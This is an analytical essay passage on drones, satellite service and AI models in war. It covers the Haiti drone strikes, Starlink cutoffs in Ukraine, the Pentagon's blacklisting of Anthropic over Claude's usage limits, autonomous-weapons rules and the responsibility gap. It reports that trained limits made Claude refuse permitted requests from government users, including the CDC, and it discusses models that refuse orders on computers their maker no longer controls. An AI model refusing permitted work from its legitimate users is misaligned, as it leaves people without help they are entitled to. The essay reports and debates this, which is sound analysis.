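No court is known to have tried anyone over a drone strike in Haiti. BINUH wrote in January 2026 that it had no information that the authorities had opened investigations into deaths in these operations. Haiti has since provided premises and prosecutors for two special judicial units, one for mass crimes and one for financial crimes, but in August BINUH was still urging the units to begin their first investigations.

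The legal dispute is about whether the drone strikes are policing or war. Police may kill only as a last resort, to protect someone from an imminent threat. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called most of the strikes likely unlawful, the Miami Herald reported. Gorkowski described "a war situation". The law of war would give the task force more freedom to attack fighters, but would still require it to distinguish them from residents and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Prosecutors could in principle hold the officials in charge liable through command responsibility, but would first need to know who gave each order. The government has not told the international community who belongs to the task force or what its mandate is, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*.

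The US government has more influence over Vectus than it uses. The State Department licensed the company to export defence services to Haiti, so it could probably end much of Vectus's work by withdrawing the licence. Yet a State Department official told Reuters that the US government had no oversight of the company's operations, and the Pentagon wants closer ties with the task force. American courts have convicted private contractors, including four Blackwater guards who killed Iraqi civilians in 2007, but President Trump pardoned the four.

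### Rebels and governments as users

Myanmar is the closest thing to a test of whether cheap drones give ordinary people power, as Smith thought guns once did. They did for about three years, while the rebels could buy plenty of drones and the army had few jammers. Then the army bought the same machines in larger numbers and got the supplier's government to obstruct the rebels. Low prices helped the rebels first, but over time they helped the army more because it had revenue, factories and powerful allies.

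Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Haiti's gangs, unlike Myanmar's rebels, used drones much. However, prosecutors have investigated 36 people over an alleged purchase of drones in the Dominican Republic for the gangs, and released 23 of them. If the gangs acquire drones and jammers, the task force could lose its advantage quickly, as the rebels did in Myanmar.

The two users also differ in how much they needed public support. Myanmar's rebels relied on local people for recruits and money, and their drones made that support more useful without replacing it. Fils-Aimé could begin bombing with a hired foreign company before he had enough police or an electoral mandate. That gives the dominance argument limited support, because a government bought the ability to kill more than a thousand people without first winning the cooperation of the neighbourhoods it bombed. But it couldn't buy control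 of those neighbourhoods. In Myanmar, rebel infantry were ready to occupy a base after drones attacked it, whereas Port-au-Prince had too few police who could stay after a raid.

### Taking away the pilot

Myanmar's rebels ran short of drones, ammunition and clear radio channels, and Haiti ran short of police. A shortage of pilots didn't hold back either campaign, so replacing pilots with software would have helped only where it let drones get past jammers. That could have restored some of the rebels' advantage, but only if they could still smuggle in the necessary computers. The army could have bought the same computers openly, so neither side's record shows who would have gained more.

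In Haiti, automation would matter more because it would remove the chance of an operator refusing a target than because it would reduce the number of people needed. The task force already needs only a small group of operators. Most of them may be foreigners with no family in the areas they target, and nobody outside the task force knows whether any of them has ever refused. Software would also have to identify gang members in a city where they wear no uniform, many are children, and some joined under threat. Human operators have often got this wrong, but we can't tell from their record whether software would do better.

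## Companies that can refuse or cut off service: Starlink and Anthropic

An army can't stockpile a communications service. Ukraine's soldiers send much of their drone video through the Starlink satellite network, and SpaceX, the American company that runs it, can disconnect a terminal within minutes. The Pentagon came to fear a similar cutoff from Anthropic, whose AI model Claude it used on secret networks. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of Claude. SpaceX had far more power over Ukraine than Anthropic had over the Pentagon, mainly because Ukraine had no good alternative and the Pentagon had several.

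### Why the front depends on Starlink

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine's army was using. Two days later Fedorov, then the minister for digital affairs, publicly asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for help. Musk switched Starlink on over Ukraine the same day. By spring 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals, and Poland had paid for roughly half of them.

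Older communications satellites sit about 36,000 km above the equator, while Starlink's fly at about 550 km. A radio signal travels 300,000 km a second, so the trip up and down takes 240 milliseconds for the older satellites and about 4 for Starlink's. Ground equipment adds some delay to both. A remote pilot using an older satellite would wait almost half a second between moving the stick and seeing the result, because the command and the returning picture each make the trip. That delay makes steering very hard.

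Most FPV drones don't carry a Starlink terminal, because their pilots steer them by radio or optical fibre. Their crews still depend on Starlink, since it usually carries the reconnaissance video that command posts use to choose targets. Some heavy bomber drones, sea drones and ground robots carry a terminal so that an operator can control them from hundreds of kilometres away. On 24 July 2025 the whole Starlink network failed for about two and a half hours, and Brovdi, the drone forces' commander, reported that it was down along the entire front.

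SpaceX can see where each terminal is and which account it belongs to, so it can refuse service to a particular area, a single device or anything that moves too fast. Users can't get round this by rewriting the software, as they did with DJI's drones, because the satellites still wouldn't connect to a terminal that SpaceX had blocked.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) gave the first detailed account of SpaceX restricting a Ukrainian attack. Isaacson wrote that in September 2022 Musk told his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection and washed ashore.

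Musk replied that there had been no coverage near Crimea to turn off. By his account, Ukraine had urgently asked him to extend coverage to Sevastopol, and he refused because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. He later said that American sanctions prevented him from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden. Isaacson accepted the correction and said the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage there.

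The corrected version is better for Musk, since declining to extend a service is different from withdrawing it during an attack, but the result for the Ukrainian crews was the same. The refusal only delayed them. Sea drones reached Sevastopol on 29 October and damaged at least one ship.

The second case is more serious and less certain. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact with one another, reconnaissance drones stopped sending video, and artillery crews who relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit targets. Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, although they took the town some weeks later.

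SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Musk had written a few months earlier that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals. Some of the outages that autumn could also have a more innocent explanation. SpaceX was limiting service to areas that Ukraine held, to keep Russians from using it, and soldiers who advanced quickly could move beyond the covered area. That would explain why terminals failed in newly captured villages, but not an order to cut off units that already had service, which is what Reuters' sources described.

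According to the same sources, Musk feared that a Russian defeat might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. American officials had the same fear that autumn, so his judgement wasn't unusual. But Musk made his decision alone, while officials who restrain an ally answer to a president and to Congress.

SpaceX has also limited the service for other reasons. In October 2022, according to CNN, 1,300 Ukrainian army terminals lost their connection because nobody had paid the monthly fee of $2,500 each. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be used as a weapon. Later that year the Pentagon confirmed signing a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave an elected government more say over the service.

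The American government can also use the company's control for its own ends. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not sign a deal over its minerals. Musk said this was false. Whether or not the negotiators made the threat, it would have been believable, because the American government, unlike Ukraine's, can regulate SpaceX.

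### The registration of terminals in 2026

SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian units bought thousands of terminals through other countries. By January 2026 they were mounting them on attack drones. A drone with a terminal is hard to jam, and its pilot can steer it into a moving target far behind the front. Ukraine's new defence minister, Fedorov, asked SpaceX to stop Russian drones from using Starlink.

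SpaceX first made terminals shut down when they moved faster than about 75 km/h, which is slower than most attack drones fly. In early February, Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals. Civilians registered theirs at public service centres, and army units through a military system. SpaceX disconnected every terminal in the country that was not on the list, including those of Russian troops on occupied land.

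Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many places. He was not neutral, but Russian military bloggers also complained bitterly about losing Starlink. AFP calculated from the Institute for the Study of War's maps that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, or about one part in 3,000 of the country. The institute thought the Ukrainians were probably taking advantage of the shutdown. Russian soldiers were also losing Telegram, a messaging app that many of them used, because their own government was slowing it down.

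Russian units went back to field cables, radio relays and larger dishes that point at Russian satellites. These are slower to set up, and a large dish is easier for a drone to find. Some Russians offered Ukrainians money to register terminals for them. A Russian company, Bureau 1440, is building a network similar to Starlink but started years later.

Ukraine also looked for an alternative. The European company Eutelsat runs the OneWeb satellites, and Germany pays for some Ukrainian users' access. In April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive told Reuters that Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 of its terminals, which is fewer than one for every 50 Starlink terminals there. She hoped to add between 5,000 and 10,000, enough to replace at most a fifth of Ukraine's Starlink terminals.

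The list also gave Ukraine's defence ministry new power over its own army. Volunteers had bought many of the terminals at the front, and some Ukrainian units lost their connection because they had registered late. The ministry now knows which unit has which terminal and could ask SpaceX to disconnect any of them, including those used by a rebellious commander's units.

Starlink is the strongest example for the dependence argument, since a foreign company can weaken an army within hours by cutting off service. But the example applies best at a front line, where shells have destroyed the mobile phone masts and cables. A ruler who wants to control his own capital already has a working phone network under his authority. His opponents may need satellites more than he does. During the Iranian government's internet shutdown in January 2026, some Iranians used smuggled Starlink terminals to send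 out videos.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A former Trump administration official who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional says the Biden administration negotiated the original agreement for secret work and the Trump administration expanded it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the later dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from facts that neither side contested.

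From March 2025 national security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the public one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025.

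That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead of applying its own list of restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote the existing rules.

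On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, the same month, reportedly with some help from Claude (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). An Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation that the court order does not name. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, took this as a challenge to the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

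Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

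Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a risk and told every military contractor to end all business with it, including non-military work. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

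OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It claimed three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the wording OpenAI published is much weaker, according to Lawfare. It restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it relies largely on a Pentagon directive that Hegseth can rewrite. The surveillance clause forbids only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. Another rival, xAI, accepted no restrictions.

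Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had just described Anthropic as a hostile company in a memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks failed.

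### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. In April a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon got its AI during a war.

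| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What creates the risk | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the company's First Amendment right to free speech. The only official justification for the government's decision was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one working day after Hegseth announced it. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't, the government said its real concern was that the company might corrupt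 a future version. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do this. She also struck down the order to military contractors and the government-wide ban.

The D.C. Circuit, in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the fact that Anthropic trains limits into Claude and that these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused to answer some of the agency's questions, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

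The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company that had built limits into its model once could do so again, and Katsas accepted that a defence system might then "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He also rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term. The Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy.

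Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something hostile or deceptive when it follows "sabotage" in a list. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that openly insists on limits the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* makes a similar point about software companies that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the broader reading that Henderson rejected, SpaceX, which can shut off a terminal remotely from California, would seem to fit the definition better than Anthropic does.

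On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied a law about hostile foreigners to ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

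### Where the model runs

Michael's first fear, that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle, would have been reasonable if Claude ran on Anthropic's own computers. Most people use AI models this way. They send questions to a company's data centre, where its computers work out the answers, and the company can close their accounts at any moment.

Claude Gov works differently. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and outside cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the Northern District of California case, Anthropic then can't read the questions, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing was a contract term, and the company might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

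A supplier can cut off service to a model in a data centre only if it controls the computers there. A cloud company that runs those computers may be able to cut off service when the model's maker can't. If the model runs on an edge device, neither company has a link to cut.

| Where the software runs | Who can stop it today | What its maker can withhold later |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own data centre | The maker | All further service |
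| A data centre under the Pentagon's or a contractor's control | The Pentagon, the contractor or a cloud company | New models and technical help |
| An edge device in a drone | Whoever has the drone | Updates for new targets and new jamming |

A company could regain the power to cut off a drone by making its software require the company's permission every day. Few armies would accept this, because an enemy could then ground their drones by jamming the signal.

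Large models can't run on small drones yet. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter took one byte. The largest Raspberry Pi has 16 gigabytes, so it would take 63 of them to hold the model. The trillion figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. A program that only recognises vehicles can fit into a few megabytes.

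For now, if a supplier withdrew a large model, the army using it would sort intelligence and choose targets more slowly, and probably less accurately. The small programs on the army's drones would still work.

Limits that a company trains into a model, by contrast, go wherever the model goes. The model may refuse certain orders even on a computer the company has no access to. This is the closest that software comes to a soldier who won't fire, and it is what worried Katsas. An army that has the model's parameters could probably train the refusal away, as researchers have done with published models, but it would need people with the right skills.

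The ruling creates a problem for one of Forethought's safeguards, in which Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse to take part in a coup. A coup isn't a lawful use, so the Pentagon could accept such a refusal and still demand all lawful uses. But if the Pentagon didn't want the AI to be able to refuse, the majority's reading of the law would let it treat the company that built the AI as a security risk. Suppliers now have a good reason to ask the Pentagon's permission before they build AI that can refuse its orders.

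### Who should decide

The main argument against corporate vetoes is that Americans can vote out a president who misuses the army, but not Musk or Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compares Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the military a jet with a list of things it may not bomb. A practical argument is that commanders have to plan as if a tool won't work when they can't be sure it will.

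The events in Ukraine support both arguments. Voters had elected Zelensky, and his soldiers were fighting an invader on their own land. If Reuters' account is right, a foreign businessman weakened their offensive because he disagreed with them about the risk of escalation. Even someone who shares his fear of nuclear war should be uneasy about that.

Defenders of Anthropic can answer that it never claimed such power. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its vendor. The Washington Examiner, despite its comparison, also accepts that a private company may decide whom it sells to.

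Michael described an arrangement that is harder to defend. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, an official who needed to use Claude for a forbidden purpose in an emergency would have had to wait for the company's answer, which would come close to an operational veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

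The harm a supplier's refusal can do depends largely on when it comes. If a company states its limits before the sale, the army can accept them or buy something else, and nobody's life depends on the answer. But if it withdraws a service during a battle, soldiers who had no warning may die. Most objections to corporate vetoes are about this kind of withdrawal. A refusal trained into an AI model falls somewhere between the two, since the company builds it in beforehand but the user may only discover it during a battle. Thorough testing would reduce that danger but not remove it.

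Suppliers also know things that buyers don't. Anthropic had trained Claude and studied how it fails, so its view that Claude was not ready for autonomous killing deserved some weight. A parachute maker who says a parachute is unsafe above a certain height isn't usurping anyone's command. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was different because it was about whether Americans should allow the surveillance, not whether Claude could do it well. Anthropic's technical knowledge gave it less authority on that question, although it was as free as anyone else to decline the work.

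Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that the Pentagon was asking for more than permission, because Anthropic would have had to create new models that would do the two things. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force a web designer to make wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs, and Özden thinks the same principle protects a company from having to build such a model. This argument is strongest if the government compels the work, for example under the Defense Production Act, and weaker if it merely buys from another company.

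The democratic argument also assumes that voters can still remove the government. When a leader is using the army to escape an election or a court, his claim to speak for the voters is in dispute, and a supplier's refusal may do some good. The phrase "all lawful uses" offers little protection then, because in the short run the leader's own lawyers decide what is lawful. But nobody can count on a company to recognise when this is happening, or to put the constitution ahead of its contract.

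### When a rival steps in

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything it is known to have wanted to do. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors", and OpenAI's quick deal proved him right. Switching models took effort, but the Pentagon had allowed itself six months and could keep using Claude in the meantime.

Suppose four companies can each supply a good enough model, and each has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, compared with 50% if there were only one supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several companies as protection against hidden loyalties, but this also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses.

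The companies do not decide independently, since each has seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It survived comfortably, and on 19 November it sold shares worth $81.3 billion on the stock market, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A company that sells only to the military could not have afforded to refuse. Hegseth's order to contractors would also have put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, so Lin's decision to strike down the order matters more to the next company that wants to refuse than the loss of the contract does.

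A supplier keeps its leverage when nobody else can offer what it sells. In April 2026, weeks after Trump's ban, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael later called Mythos a separate matter of national security, and on 20 November he still told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war. The government enforced its principle about vetoes on Claude, which had several substitutes, but was much more flexible about Mythos, which had none. Ukraine has had to be just as flexible with Musk since 2022 because it depends on Starlink.

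Rival suppliers could restore the veto by agreeing to refuse the same uses, but they would risk breaking competition law, and xAI's readiness to accept any terms suggests that it would not join. The suppliers' employees might be easier to unite. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI kept its contract. To stop a government from using a model, enough employees at every company capable of the work would have to refuse to do it.

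## Legal responsibility: the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva talks

A legal rule could keep a ruler dependent on soldiers by requiring a human decision before every attack, or it could make whoever commands the machines afraid of a trial. The best-known rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years but have not yet agreed on a ban.

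### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that engineers must design weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). How much human judgment the rule requires depends largely on the word "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it as unclear as it had been in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, noted that changing the phrase would have been a major step because American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

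In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that people can exercise judgment over a weapon by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, without controlling it manually. By this standard, an officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves the individual targets. This standard is much weaker than requiring a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

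The directive also requires engineers to test the hardware and software thoroughly, including under realistic conditions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before troops receive them. Weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, such as the Phalanx, don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. The Department of Defense says anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. One official, quoted by DoD ManTech, called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change".

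The directive leaves out cyber weapons and mines. More importantly for political control, it applies only to the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA and that no government-wide policy covers police or border forces. A president who wanted autonomous drones over American cities could give them to an agency outside the directive, although other laws might prevent this.

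### A rule under revision

The directive is an internal order that the defense secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A memorandum from President Trump dated 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

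The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. This is a sensible precaution against software that acts without orders, but it offers no protection when an illegal order comes from the top of the chain.

The military also revised its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026. The revision is unpublished, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes what it contains. The revision describes a move from humans starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area.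 A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the guidance, which describes what the military may do later.

Congress could put the rules in a statute, which a defense secretary couldn't change alone. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

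### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, as with most existing combatant commands, of which The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* counts 11. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning roughly that it could buy equipment and shape careers as the Army or Navy does.

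The command is still being planned. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the preparations with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, and both report directly to Hegseth. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

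Trump can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

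The plan bears on Forethought's proposal that no single person should direct enough military AI to seize power. The new commander probably wouldn't control every robot in the armed forces. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that his job would mostly be to develop and supply them, that regional commanders would presumably use them in war, and that each service would have its own part of the organisation. But he would have a large influence on how engineers design the machines, including how the machines behave during a constitutional crisis. A bad decision about that behaviour could affect every unit that receives them.

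### Who answers for six deaths

Suppose an American battalion sends an autonomous drone to search a road for rocket launchers. The drone mistakes a lorry loaded with pipes for a launcher and kills six civilians. A sergeant launched the drone, a lieutenant colonel approved the mission, and a company built the drone to the Pentagon's specification.

The sergeant is probably innocent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which the United States hasn't joined, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to attack them, and the sergeant meant to destroy a launcher. American military law also has lesser offences, such as negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. If the screen had warned him that the camera was faulty and he had launched anyway, a court martial might convict him of one of those.

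Command responsibility fits the lieutenant colonel badly because it requires a crime by someone under his command. The rule became famous in 1946, when the US Supreme Court let stand the death sentence of General Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control Japanese troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Prosecutors today must show that the commander had effective control of the offenders and failed to act on crimes he knew or should have known about. The sergeant committed no crime, and the drone can't commit one because it has no intentions, so the lieutenant colonel can answer only for his own decision to use it.

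How bad that decision was depends on what he knew about the drone's mistakes. Suppose tests had shown that 2% of its attacks hit civilians by mistake. One launch will probably go well, but a commander who orders 200 attacks should expect about four mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

He can be almost certain that the drones will kill some civilians, without knowing whom. That can't be enough to make him a criminal, because human pilots make mistakes too. If the pilots he would otherwise have sent hit civilians 4% of the time, he has halved the number of mistakes. But if tests had shown an error rate of 40%, a prosecutor could argue that he didn't care whom he killed. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that kind of recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC's statute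 seems to require more.

Lawyers should have examined the drone before the battalion received it. Countries that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all uses, and the United States, which hasn't joined, does similar reviews under its own rules. These reviews prevent some harm, but they are usually secret and give victims no right to compensation. In September 2026 Hegseth told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The limit wouldn't cover the drone in this example, but ten days would be very little time to study how software behaves on roads where it has never operated.

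The state is easier to hold responsible than any individual. Under international law, it is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and whether they use a drone or a shell. If the attack broke the law of war, the United States owes compensation. But the victims' families can rarely collect it, because American law bars claims arising from combat and foreign courts usually treat other states as immune. Their own government could press the claim for them, but if a ruler kills his own citizens, that government is itself responsible for the deaths.

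That leaves the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a father sued the maker of a helicopter in which his son, a Marine pilot, had drowned after a crash. He argued that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. A drone maker that reported the 2% error rate and built what the Pentagon ordered would have a good defence.

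A real case resembles this example. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically and correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members believed it was diving to attack them. No court tried anyone. Families sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, and in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the deaths arose from combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far that protection extends to contractors. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, about $250,000 per victim.

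### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a case like the lorry isn't just a weakness in the current law. His argument has five steps:

1. A war is just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. Programmers can't fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's choices if they warned the army that it might choose badly.
3. Commanders can't fairly answer for those choices either, because they can neither predict nor control them.
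4. The machine can't answer for them, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to control every shot but are too young to bear full responsibility themselves. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a phrase Andreas Matthias used in 2004 about learning machines in general.

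Many of the replies reject the third step. A commander doesn't have to predict each choice to be responsible for taking a risk, just as someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is responsible without knowing which child it will bite. Marcus Schulzke (2013) adds that armies already divide responsibility among the many people who plan an operation, and could do the same for autonomous weapons. Michael Robillard (2018) denies that the machine chooses anything. In his view it carries out decisions its designers made earlier, so any moral responsibility is still theirs.

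Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) dispute the first step. Engineers build bridges to an agreed standard of safety, and when a sound bridge fails in a freak storm, people may die without anyone being to blame. They think a robot could be acceptable in the same way if it puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. Armies already accept deaths for which nobody stands trial. In 2015 an American aircraft with a human crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, because it found that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital.

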